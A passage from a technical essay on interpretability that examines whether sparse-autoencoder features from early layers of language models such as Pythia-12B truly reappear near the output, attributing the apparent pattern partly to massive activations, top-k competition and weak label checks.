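# Do features return at later layers? Testing one layer's sparse autoencoder on the rest of a language model

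## What it means for a feature to return at a later layer

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers to predict the next one. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents internally, such as "this noun is plural" or "this passage is in French". A feature present at one layer may be absent at another. Some researchers have reported that features from the first layers disappear in the middle of the network and return near the output, which they interpret as a sign that the model sets early information aside and later restores it.

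The evidence for that reading comes from training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations of one layer and then running it on the others. Interpreting the result takes some knowledge of what the layers have in common and what the autoencoder computes.

### The residual stream

For every token position the model keeps one long vector of numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer, or block, then makes two additions to it. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms what is there at the position itself. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, write the update for block $\ell$ as

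$$b^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}(\text{LayerNorm}(h^{\ell-1})), \qquad h^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \text{MLP}(\text{LayerNorm}(b^{\ell})).$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the stream after block $\ell$, and LayerNorm rescales the vector before each step uses it. The Pythia models, a family of open models common in this research, differ slightly in that both steps use the same input and the block adds the two results together (Oskin, 2026, *Through the Looking Glass*).

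The bookkeeping is the same either way. If $a^{\ell}$ and $m^{\ell}$ stand for the vectors that the attention step and the MLP of block $\ell$ add, the stream after block $B$ is a running sum:

$$h^{B} = h^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{B} (a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}).$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that, because blocks can only add to the stream, whatever one block adds stays there unless another block deletes it by adding its negative. They saw hints that some components do this, among them MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. They also gave the scarcity of room in the stream as a reason to expect deletion. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

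A feature usually corresponds to a direction in this space rather than to a single coordinate. If the unit vector $u$ is the direction for "plural noun", the dot product $u \cdot h^{\ell}$ measures how much of it the stream contains after block $\ell$, and the running sum gives the change between layers $A$ and $B$:

$$u\cdot h^{B} - u\cdot h^{A} = \sum_{\ell=A+1}^{B} u\cdot(a^{\ell}+m^{\ell}).$$

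All layers share one vector space, so the subtraction is valid. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the model uses $u$ for plural nouns at both layers.

### The sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition: the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs to undo the overlap by finding a large stock of directions, a few of which suffice to rebuild any one activation vector. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

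$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$, subtracts an offset and computes one number for each hidden unit, or latent. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by that latent's own vector, its decoder direction, and adds everything up to form the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises

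$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total activation, which pushes most latents to zero.

A latent fires when its value is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues describe one that fires almost exclusively on apostrophes. When they removed it from the stream, the model's prediction of the letter "s" fell more than any other, as one would expect, since "s" often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's". That latent is a good candidate for a feature of the model, but many others are less clear. A latent is part of the autoencoder and may not capture anything that the model itself represents.

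Gao and colleagues reach sparsity by another route, which Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, had proposed for image data. A top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents and zeroes the rest,

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})),$$

and the penalty drops out of the loss. A latent now fires when it survives the cut with a positive value. This changes what silence means. A ReLU latent has a threshold of its own, while a top-k latent competes with all the others and can fall silent with its own score unchanged, simply because $k$ rivals have overtaken it.

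Good reconstruction is limited evidence, because an SAE could in principle achieve it with latents that have no structure worth studying. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading its directions densely through the space.

### Running the autoencoder on another layer

The basic test is short. A researcher trains an SAE on the activations of layer $A$, the training layer, and freezes its weights. The researcher then runs texts through the language model, collects the activations at layer $B$, the test layer, and feeds them to the frozen SAE. The test yields a record of which latents fire and a score for how well the SAE rebuilds the activations. That score is usually the explained variance,

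$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An SAE that does no better than always giving the mean scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Explained variance can easily be negative away from the training layer. Suppose one coordinate is 9 or 11 equally often at the test layer, and the SAE, trained on smaller values, always reconstructs it as 7. The squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Always guessing the coordinate's mean, also 10, would give an average squared error of 1, so the explained variance is 1 − 10/1 = −9. The score also depends on which mean the researcher uses in the denominator. If it is the training layer's mean, and that was 7, the same reconstruction scores 0.

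The two results can disagree because a top-k SAE picks $k$ latents for any input, even activations unlike its training data. Latents can therefore keep firing at a layer where the reconstruction is useless. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) ran the test on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and reported that early-layer features re-emerge near the output.

### Five states of affairs behind one observation

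Persistence means that a feature stays present at every layer between two depths. Return means that it is present, then absent for several layers, then present again for the same input. Papers also call this "reactivation" or "re-emergence". The input must be the same because an average over many texts can dip and recover with depth even if one group of texts produces the early peak and a different group produces the late one. Rewriting is the causal claim that a later block adds the feature to the stream again, rather than the stream carrying it forward.

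If a latent from an early layer fires on a token at layer 2 and again at layer 35, at least five different things could be happening inside the model.

The stream may carry the feature forward. In "the keys to the cabinet", an early block marks "keys" as plural, no later block cancels the mark, and it is still there at layer 35. *Talking Heads*, a study of how layers communicate, describes two language models in which earlier layers write a feature into a small subspace of the stream and later layers read it out. If the latent was inactive in between, the cause is the encoder, because the feature was in the stream throughout.

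A model could also remove the feature and write it again. In the French fragment "Le chat dort sur le", an early block might add a vector marking the text as French, a middle block might cancel that vector while the model computes what a cat is likely to sleep on, and a late block might add it back so that the next word comes out in French. Only this case is a return in the strict sense. Showing it requires evidence that the feature was absent in the middle and that some block put it back. Researchers look for that block by splitting the residual stream into the contributions of single blocks.

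Alternatively, the same direction can represent a different property at a later layer. In "a very, very good film", the residual stream at the first "very" contains the vector for "very" at early layers because that is the current word. Near the output, it may contain the same vector because the model predicts that "very" will come next (leaving the comma aside). An SAE latent on that direction would fire at both early and late layers, but for different properties. This overlap is especially likely in some models, including Oskin's main test model, a 12-layer network based on the design of GPT-2 small. It uses the same token vectors for input and output, and its top layer writes its prediction in those vectors.

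A feature can also keep its meaning while its direction changes. In "the film was not good", an early layer might mark "good" as negated along one direction and a later layer along another. The early layer's SAE would then miss the feature at the later layer, although the model still has it. Oskin reports something close to this for the token itself, which the bottom two layers of his model erase from the token directions and store elsewhere. Studies using probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions fit to activations, find a similar pattern for more abstract content. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probe directions for a model's preferences fall into an early group (layers 2 to 17) and a late group (layers 29 to 59) that are close to orthogonal, and that early probes predict poorly from late activations. Probes can also transfer poorly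 because the early layers don't yet represent the content. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reaches this conclusion after finding that probes from layers 1 to 3 fail at every later layer, while probes from layers 4 to 7 work almost perfectly throughout those layers. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to check whether the early probe works at its own layer.

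Finally, the same latent may fire at two layers because they share a statistical property rather than a feature. Many models have massive activations, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. A latent might fire on "Once" in "Once upon a time" only because of that large value, yet seem to represent fairy-tale openings. It would then fire just as well on "Invoice" at the top of a bill, at any layer where the value is large.

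Massive activations distort the reconstruction score too. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in middle layers a single direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. If $w_1$ is the share of that direction, the unexplained variance splits into

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

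where FVU is the unexplained fraction, PC1 the dominant direction and "content" everything outside it. With $w_1$ near 1, the content hardly counts. The SAEs of Delisle and Tan for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance and still missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. That was at the training layer. At a test layer with the same dominant direction, a high score could go together with even less of the content.

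### Consequences for monitoring and editing

These distinctions matter in practice to anyone who monitors a model for a property at one layer, or removes the property there, and assumes that the result holds at another layer.

| What happens between the layers | Watching the same latent at the later layer | Removing the feature at the earlier layer |
|---|---|---|
| The stream carries the feature forward | Works, if the encoder still responds | Tends to last |
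| A block removes it and another writes it again | Works late, correctly shows nothing in between | May fail, if the later block draws on other information |
| The direction changes meaning | Gives alarms about something else | Need not affect the later use of the direction |
| The meaning changes direction | Misses the property | Works only if the later direction depends on the earlier one |
| The layers share a statistical property | Gives alarms on unrelated text | May disturb the model in general ways |

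A probe used as a monitor can do worse than chance when it is applied to a different layer from the one it was trained on. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) applies early-layer probes to late-layer activations on a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On contradictions that the model got wrong, the early probe systematically classified the late activations as the opposite relation. A non-linear probe had an error rate of 83.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The pattern was less clear in some of the models. According to the paper, a general shift in the activations could contribute to these errors, but they would mislead anyone relying on the probe whatever their cause.

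The depth of an edit matters a good deal. In Oskin's model, a vector he added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the output, while one he added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted latents that each stand for a single word. With one family of SAEs, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its former rank 96 to 98% of the time. With two other families, the damage tended to last. The recovery could mean that later blocks wrote the word again, or that the deleted latent had held only one of several copies in the stream. Removing the word would require a different edit in each case.

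## The Pythia-12B study that reported features returning near the output

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit studied when and where a language model represents school subjects such as physics and law. They tracked latents across training checkpoints, the layers of the finished model, and models of different sizes. The report that features return near the output comes from the comparison across layers, which takes up about a page of the paper and a short appendix.

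### From exam questions to labelled latents

The main model was Pythia-12B, which has 36 blocks and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. The researchers fed it 26,074 questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept only the state at the final token of each question, which gave them one vector per question at each depth. The SAE they chose for labelling had 512 latents and k = 1, so a question can activate only one latent, and the reconstruction is an offset plus a single scaled direction.

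A language model then gave each latent a short label based on questions that activated it. Examples are "Newton's Laws Applications" and "Warrantless Searches and Privacy". To check a label, the researchers took five questions on which the latent fired and five on which it was silent, and tested how well the label predicted which were which. They scored the predictions with

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

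where $TP$ counts the firings that the label predicts, $FN$ the firings that it misses, and $FP$ the silent questions on which it wrongly predicts a firing. Only latents with a score above 0.9 stayed in the study.

The last step connected latents to subjects. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector, processed every label and the name of every subject. If $v_j$ is the vector for the label of latent $j$ and $u_q$ the vector for subject $q$, their similarity is

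$$s_{j,q} = \frac{u_q \cdot v_j}{\|u_q\|\,\|v_j\|},$$

and a latent counted towards a subject when this was at least 0.3. "Mathematical Problem Solving" matched Mathematics at 0.707. The best match for History was "Social Dynamics and Influence", at 0.387.

### What the frozen autoencoders did at other depths

The researchers first compared the layers directly, using the cosine similarity of their activations, and found three groups. Layers 1 to 3 are close to the token embeddings. Layers 4 to 35, which the researchers call the processing core, resemble one another but differ from the layers at both ends. Layer 36 forms its own group.

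They then ran SAEs from several layers on the rest of the network. The SAEs from layers 0 and 2 were very active in early layers, much less active in the middle, and partly recovered in later layers, especially the last one. The SAEs from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around the layers they were trained on. The SAE from layer 30 stayed active over a broader range of upper layers, which they interpret as a sign of stable high-level representations that matter for prediction.

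The appendix breaks the pattern down by subject. Latents for most subjects fire strongly in the first three blocks, almost stop firing in the middle and come back at block 36. Those for History and Business vanish after block 3 and return sharply at the end, while those for Philosophy keep a signal of 3–4% until about block 11. The authors conclude that the model distils and re-inserts each subject's cues at slightly different points in the network. They write that the network "temporarily hides early lexical axes during computation before restoring them for final ...".

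### The case for word-level detail at both ends

The Pythia-12B study suggests that early and late layers both deal with details of particular tokens, while the layers between them work on something more abstract. A good argument for this is that a language model has to both read and produce words. Given a question about table salt, it first has to register words such as "sodium", and a latent for chemical vocabulary would fire. The middle layers might then work out which element gives up an electron, and the exact wording no longer matters for that. Near the output, the model has to choose a word, perhaps "chloride", so a representation of chemical vocabulary becomes useful again. Since room in the residual stream is limited, clearing that representation away in the meantime would free space for other information.

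Studies of other models support parts of this account. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied latents that fire on a large share of tokens and found structural features in early layers, semantic ones in the middle and output-oriented signals in the last layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined about two million latents in Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and found that those shared across 9 to 15 languages were mostly in early to middle layers. The paper connects this with the view that early layers turn words into meanings independent of any language and late layers translate those meanings back into words.

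However, neither study shows the same features near both the input and the output. Sun and colleagues describe early signals about the structure of the input and late signals about the output. In the multilingual study, most of the 540 latents specific to one language were in the middle to late layers. If early layers held the word-level detail of each language in a form that the SAEs could find, we would expect a second cluster near the input. Pythia also learns separate token vectors for input and output, so a word's direction at the start of the model needn't resemble its direction at the end.

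Exam questions are also an awkward test of the idea. If a prompt lists the answer options and stops just before the answer, the next token is probably a letter such as "B", and chemical vocabulary barely helps predict it. If the authors' explanation is right, the late firing should depend on the word the model is about to produce. One could test this by asking each question in two formats, one that calls for a letter and one that calls for prose, and checking whether the late latents change.

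### A dictionary with 211 working latents

An SAE usually has more latents than the stream has dimensions. This one has 512 latents for 5,120 dimensions, and only 211 of the latents ever fired during training. Because k = 1, every reconstruction during training was a common offset plus a multiple of one of at most 211 directions.

An autoencoder of this kind mostly sorts questions into groups. If every question activates one latent, the average working latent fires on 26,074/211, or about 124, questions. The groups may well be meaningful, but they can't overlap, so a question about the price of grain in ancient Rome could activate a latent for economics or one for history, but not both.

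This makes it hard to interpret a latent that doesn't fire in the middle layers. A history latent can stop firing at layer 10 because an economics latent now scores slightly higher. A vector that the model adds to every input at a given depth could have the same effect by raising one latent's score each time. The scores of the latents that don't fire would help, since a close second on the relevant questions means something very different from a score near zero.

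### What the labels establish

With five firing and five silent examples, only two results pass the check. A perfect prediction gives an F1 of 1, and one false positive gives 10/11, or 0.91. One missed firing gives 8/9, or 0.89, which is too low. All the scores in the appendix are therefore either 1.00 or 0.91.

With only ten examples, a label that predicts correctly on four questions out of five, independently each time, would pass about 24% of the time. The check also uses equal numbers of firing and silent examples, although firings are rare in the full set. A label that matches every question on which the latent fires, but also 10% of those on which it is silent, would pass about 92% of the time. In the full set, that label would match about 2,600 silent questions in addition to the 124 on which an average latent fires, so the latent would be silent on more than 95% of the questions that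 fit its label.

The subject lists are also uncertain, because the matching compares latents' labels with subject names and ignores which questions activate the latents. "Human Perception and Interaction" counts as a physics latent, with a similarity of 0.336, and "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" counts as a chemistry latent. The three history latents are labelled "Social Dynamics and Influence", "Comparative Analysis" and "Ethical and Cultural Positions", none of which is specifically about the past.

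The table below is based on a count of the entries in the appendix. The last column shows how far a subject's percentage moves when one latent starts or stops firing.

| Subject | Latents | Found in no other subject's list | Weight of one latent (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 3 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 5 | 3 | 20.0 |
| Business | 6 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Biology | 7 | 4 | 14.3 |
| Law | 12 | 5 | 8.3 |
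| Mathematics | 14 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Physics | 17 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Economics | 25 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Philosophy | 29 | 9 | 3.4 |

The nine lists have 118 entries but only 66 different latents. All three History latents are also on the Economics and Philosophy lists, and all six Business latents are also on the Economics list, so the curves for these subjects partly show the same data. History has only three latents, so its percentage can only change in steps of 33 points, which makes a sharp return less striking.

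A more direct measure would be how often a latent fires on history questions compared with all other questions, at each depth. This is possible because MMLU and MMLU-Pro both sort their questions by subject.

### One latent could produce the Philosophy signal

The Philosophy signal of 3–4% is the main evidence that subjects disappear on different schedules. A single Philosophy latent that kept firing until block 11 while the other 28 were silent would produce about the same signal, since one latent in 29 is 3.4%. The match doesn't prove that this happened.

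With k = 1, a single latent could easily produce this pattern. If the activations in blocks 4 to 11 share a large component, the same latent could fire on nearly every question, whatever its subject. Nine of the Philosophy latents appear on no other list. If the latent that fired were one of these nine, Philosophy would show a faint signal and every other subject would show none. The signal could then stop after block 11 because a different latent fired instead. Listing which latents fire at each block, and on how many questions, would show whether this explanation is right.

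It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The appendix caption describes them as averages over the questions, but a question can activate only one latent, so an average taken question by question could never exceed 3.4% for Philosophy. The authors call 3–4% faint, which suggests that the curves go well above it. If so, the percentages probably count latents that fire on any question in the set, and a latent that fires on one question could count as much as one that fires on a thousand.

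Such a count can't show that a feature returns in the strict sense, because the early and late firings may come from different questions. The "Critique of Consequentialism" feature might fire at block 2 on a question about heat transfer and at block 36 on an unrelated question about utilitarianism, and both firings would add to the Philosophy curve.

The overlap between the two sets of questions would settle this. If a latent fires on 124 questions at block 2 and 124 at block 36, and the two sets are unrelated, the expected overlap is 124²/26,074, or about 0.6 questions. Twenty shared questions would be far more than expected by chance and would show that the latent responds to something consistent at both depths. That might still be the final token or the length of the question, so a control would have to match the questions on such properties.

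### Which layer the labelled autoencoder came from

According to the appendix, the subject latents re-emerge "when the Layer-36 SAE is probed". This phrase has two possible meanings, and what needs explaining depends on which one is intended.

The labelled SAE may have been trained on block 36, the last block. If so, nearly all labelled latents would be active there by construction, because a latent must have fired on at least five questions at its training layer to pass the labelling check. Their activity at block 36 would then be the baseline and would not be evidence that features return. The surprising results would be that these latents also fire in blocks 1 to 3 and are inactive in between. The comparison across training checkpoints has the same design. The researchers used an SAE from the final checkpoint, and more than 99% of concepts were active at that checkpoint.

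Alternatively, the phrase may loosely describe an SAE from an early block that the researchers ran on block 36. The late firing would then be a real observation across layers, consistent with the main text's result for layers 0 and 2. But the labels would then describe what the latents do at an early block, and several seem too abstract for that. "Critique of Consequentialism" seems more likely to come from a late block, unless the latent only responds to words such as "utilitarian". The first reading is therefore somewhat more likely, though the wording is ambiguous.

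In the main text, SAEs from layers 0 and 2 became more active again at the last layer. This result holds however the appendix is interpreted, and it needs an explanation.

### What the final token contains after one block

Each label gives the subject of a whole question, but the SAE's input is only the state at the question's last token. The paper refers to both a layer 0 and a layer 36. A model with 36 blocks has 37 depths if the embedding is included, so layer 0 is probably the token embedding, before any block has run. Pythia handles position in the attention step rather than in the embedding, so at layer 0 all questions that end in the same token have exactly the same state, and an SAE trained there can only distinguish final tokens. The same latent fires for a law question and a biology question if both end in a question mark.

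One block later there is more to work with. Writing $e_i$ for the embedding of token $i$ and $n$ for the last position, and leaving out LayerNorm and the division of attention into several heads, the state is

$$h^{1} = e_n + \text{MLP}(e_n) + \sum_{i \le n} \alpha_i V e_i.$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ determine how much the last token takes from each earlier one, and $V$ is a learned matrix. In Pythia, the first block's MLP receives only $e_n$, because it uses the same input as the attention step. All the information about the rest of the question is therefore in the sum, a weighted mixture of the question's words.

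A mixture of words can reveal a good deal about the subject. If it includes "warrant" and "search", the question is probably about law, and a latent labeled "Warrantless Searches and Privacy" could reasonably fire. Word order has little effect on the mixture, except through the weights. The state can't yet contain much about how the words combine, such as whether the search was lawful.

Early firing could therefore still reflect the subject of the question, but only through its vocabulary. Shuffling the words of each question while keeping the last token in place would test this. Latents that respond to vocabulary should fire much as before, while the firing of latents that respond to the question's meaning should change. If the late firing changed and the early firing didn't, the two would probably reflect different properties of the text.

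### Alternative explanations for the silent middle

The blocks where latents are silent in the appendix largely coincide with the processing core in the similarity map. Latents stop firing after block 3, where the activations as a whole stop resembling the embeddings, and start again at block 36, where the activations change again. A general change in the activations could therefore explain much of the pattern without any change in the information the model encodes about the subjects.

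The SAEs from layers 10 and 15 are active mainly near their own layers, even though layers 4 to 35 closely resemble one another. This could be because a large shared component dominates the similarity measure, while the smaller, more informative part of the activations changes from layer to layer. Block 36 might also stand out simply because the researchers collected its states after the model's final normalisation, which rescales them. Delisle and Tan specify that their activations from a smaller Pythia model come from before that step.

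A dip in the middle layers can also appear in experiments where no feature could return. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) analyses a transformer for hospital records with a separate top-k SAE at each of ten depths. Each SAE had 3,072 latents for a stream of 384 dimensions and kept 16 active. In two data sets, explained variance was almost perfect at the input, lowest at layer 6 and partly recovered towards the output. Since each layer had its own dictionary, no latent could stop firing at one layer and then return at a later one. The paper attributes the dip to representations that are more distributed in the middle layers, and so harder to rebuild from a few latents. The model and the measure differ from those in the Pythia study, but the result shows that middle layers can be difficult for an SAE even when it was trained on them.

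The Pythia study also found a dip during training. The share of active concepts rose by 17.5 points between 10,000 and 20,000 steps, fell by 31.8 points over the next 10,000 and then rose by 55.9. The study suggests that the model may have reorganised its representations, or that training may have become less effective for a while. If reorganisation can stop latents from activating during training, differences in how layers represent the same content could stop them from activating at some layers.

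The results across model sizes give a similar hint. The share of active concepts rose by 92.9 percentage points from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter model. For this comparison, the researchers rotated each smaller model's activations to fit those of the 12B model, a step they don't report for the comparison across depth. One of their two measures of fit also rose sharply from the 410-million model onwards. The larger models may know more, or the SAE may respond better to activations that resemble its training data.

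### Missing measurements and later work

Sawmya and colleagues do not report the reconstruction error for the depth comparison, so the early SAEs may just be assigning each layer 36 activation to whichever latent fits least badly. Gao and colleagues recommend other tests of an SAE, two of which would be useful here. One replaces the activations with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token. The other removes individual latents and checks whether the effect on the output is limited to a few tokens. Delisle and Tan ran the first test on Pythia-1.4B at layers 3, 12 and 23, with two random seeds.

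The depth comparison doesn't report variation between seeds either. The seed can greatly affect which features an SAE learns. Across the settings that Delisle and Tan tested at additional layers, SAEs that differed only in their seed shared between about 6% and more than 70% of their features. Those SAEs kept about 64 latents active, so the figures don't carry over directly to an SAE with k = 1. But History has only three latents, so even a small difference between runs could change the curve.

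The study also did not intervene on the model. Deleting a latent's direction at layer 2 and checking whether the latent still fires at layer 36 would be a first step towards finding out whether the model carries the information forward or writes it again. The authors describe the work as primarily descriptive and say that they did not trace the patterns to the training data or to circuits inside the network. They also say that their choice of SAE and matching criteria may have caused them to miss other dynamics.

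The depth result appears to have no later version, published review or replication. The publication list of the first author, Sawmya, includes three other papers from 2025 but not this one. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary from several checkpoints together, so the dictionary isn't tied to any one checkpoint. They found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training and that more complex patterns emerge later. Their study doesn't address depth.

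The nearest later work on latents at other depths is *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which covers models from the Gemma 3, GPT-2, Mistral and Llama families but not Pythia. It studies latents that drop out although the meaning of the input stays consistent, and traces them back through earlier stages of the computation. It also distinguishes lost latents that are only weakly aligned with the activation from those that are negatively aligned, meaning that the activation points away from them. In the Gemma models, many lost latents that had been active earlier were only weakly aligned at the noun under study. In Mistral-7B, almost all of them were negatively aligned, which is a sign of stronger removal according to the paper. The same measurement on the middle layers of Pythia-12B would help show whether the model suppresses the early features there or the SAE has merely stopped detecting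 them.

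## How an encoder can fall silent and recover while the content stays the same

A latent can stop firing in the middle layers and start again near the output even if the model represents the same content throughout. A constant vector that the model adds to every activation is enough to cause this, and many language models have large, nearly constant activation values throughout their middle layers.

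### A constant added to every input

Take an SAE with two latents, no biases and k = 1, so that only the latent with the higher score fires. Its encoder rows are

$$e_1 = (1,\,0,\,0.1), \qquad e_2 = (0,\,1,\,0.3).$$

Input A is a history question and input B is an economics question. The first two coordinates encode the subject, and the third is zero at the training layer. In the middle of the network, the model adds 10 to the third coordinate of every input and does not change the other two.

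| Input | Depth | Score of latent 1 | Score of latent 2 | Latent that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0, 0) | early | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B = (0, 1, 0) | early | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A = (1, 0, 10) | middle | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B = (0, 1, 10) | middle | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Latent 1 does not fire on A at the middle layer, although its own score has doubled. If a later block removes the offset, latent 1 fires on A as before. The latent is then recorded as present, absent and present again on the history question, even though the question's subject coordinates never changed.

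The size of the offset matters. With an offset of $c$, latent 1 wins on A only while $1 + 0.1c > 0.3c$, that is, while $c$ is below 5. For any input $x$, shared direction $s$ and pair of latents $i$ and $j$, latent $j$ overtakes latent $i$ when

$$c\,(e_j - e_i)\cdot s > (e_i - e_j)\cdot x.$$

The effect depends on how differently the two encoder rows respond to the shared direction, which training may never have controlled. If the third coordinate is always zero at the training layer, it can't affect the reconstruction error, so ordinary training leaves those encoder weights at their random starting values. A larger k weakens the effect but doesn't rule it out. With k = 64, 64 latents would need to respond strongly to the offset to push out the rest.

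Replacing the test layer's mean with the training layer's takes little compute and helps check whether the offset silenced a latent. In the example, the test layer's mean is (0.5, 0.5, 10) and the training layer's is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting the first from A and adding the second gives (1, 0, 0), and latent 1 fires again. If a history latent in a real model fired again on the same questions after this replacement, the offset would be the likely reason it had stopped. If it stayed silent, the model might have removed the feature or moved it to another direction.

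Scale can have the same effect in an encoder with biases. Suppose that latent 1 scores $s + 0.5$ and latent 2 scores $1.2s$, where $s$ is the length of the activation relative to the training layer. Latent 1 scores higher at $s = 1$, by 1.5 to 1.2, but lower at $s = 4$, by 4.5 to 4.8. Activations tend to get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner reported in 2023 that the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially over the forward pass, and that in GPT-2 the first token's norm grows much faster than the others'. The normalisation at the end of the model rescales the activations, which could make latent 1 score higher again.

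### Where massive activations arise and fade

The best-studied candidates for such an offset are massive activations. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a value massive if it is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,000, while the median is 0.2. These values appear abruptly at layer 2, stay nearly constant until layer 30 and then shrink. They follow the same course in other models, appearing in the first few layers and shrinking in the last few.

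Massive activations always appear in the same few coordinates of a model's stream, and only at certain tokens. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they occur only at the first token of the text. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and models such as Mistral-7B and Phi-2 have them at other punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of".

Massive activations behave like constants that the model depends on. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set those of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, its mean accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values made no difference. Attention seems to be the reason. In the layers after massive activations appear, most of the attention goes to the tokens that have them, and the vector those tokens contribute to the attention output is almost identical at every position. The researchers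 also trained a small GPT-2 with explicit constants in its attention steps. It performed as well as one without them and developed no massive activations.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes the same stability for Qwen3-4B. Once a token's massive activation has emerged, the norm and direction of its hidden state barely change through the middle layers, and the direction is similar for different inputs.

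A component like this can dominate any comparison between layers by cosine similarity. In the example, the history question has a cosine of only 0.10 between its early vector, (1, 0, 0), and its middle vector, (1, 0, 10). The history and economics questions in the middle share only the offset, yet their cosine is 0.99. A similarity map would therefore show the middle layers as one block, separate from the early and late layers, even if the subject information were identical at every depth. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few coordinates also dominate the cosine similarity between representations in real models.

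### The match with the blocks in Pythia-12B

In the Pythia family, the size of massive activations varies across layers in a way that nearly matches the three groups in the similarity map of Pythia-12B (layers 1 to 3, 4 to 35, and 36). Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the ratio of each layer's largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. The ratio reaches 3,200 in the 12B model. One to three shallow layers and one or two deep layers have much smaller massive activations than the rest, and this difference is mostly stronger in the larger models.

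Delisle and Tan measured the dominant direction's share of the variance at each depth of Pythia-160M, which has 12 blocks. The share is 5% at the embedding, 59% after the third block and 93% after the fourth. It stays above 87% up to the ninth block, drops to between 45 and 78% in the last three, and is 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it is about 4 or 5% at every depth, so the model acquires the pattern in training.

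Massive activations may have silenced the early latents in the Pythia-12B study, but this is still a hypothesis. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues took the largest value over all positions in ten ordinary texts and used no SAE, while the Pythia-12B study covered only the final token of exam questions. Delisle and Tan did not test Pythia-12B. If massive activations in Pythia occurred only at the first token, as they do in GPT-2, the final token of a question wouldn't have them.

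Two findings make it plausible that the final token is affected anyway. First, leaving out the first position lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, compared with a drop from 97% to 4% in GPT-2. The error figures that Delisle and Tan report imply that the share is still roughly 44% among Pythia-1.4B tokens without unusually large norms. Second, attention in LLaMA2-7B adds a nearly identical vector at every position. If Pythia does the same, the final token gets a shared offset whether or not it has a massive activation itself. Nobody seems to have measured how large this offset is at the end of an exam question.

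An offset that is stable through the middle of the network also can't explain why the SAEs from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around their own layers, so something else must change between the middle layers.

Activation scale also changes during training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues report that massive activations in Pythia's early and late layers grow quickly in the first 60,000 steps and then decline, while those in the middle layers keep growing until the end. The Pythia-12B study found a drop in active concepts between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, within the period of rapid growth. An SAE from the final checkpoint might respond to that change in scale as well as to any change in what the model has learned.

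### How a dominant direction fills an autoencoder

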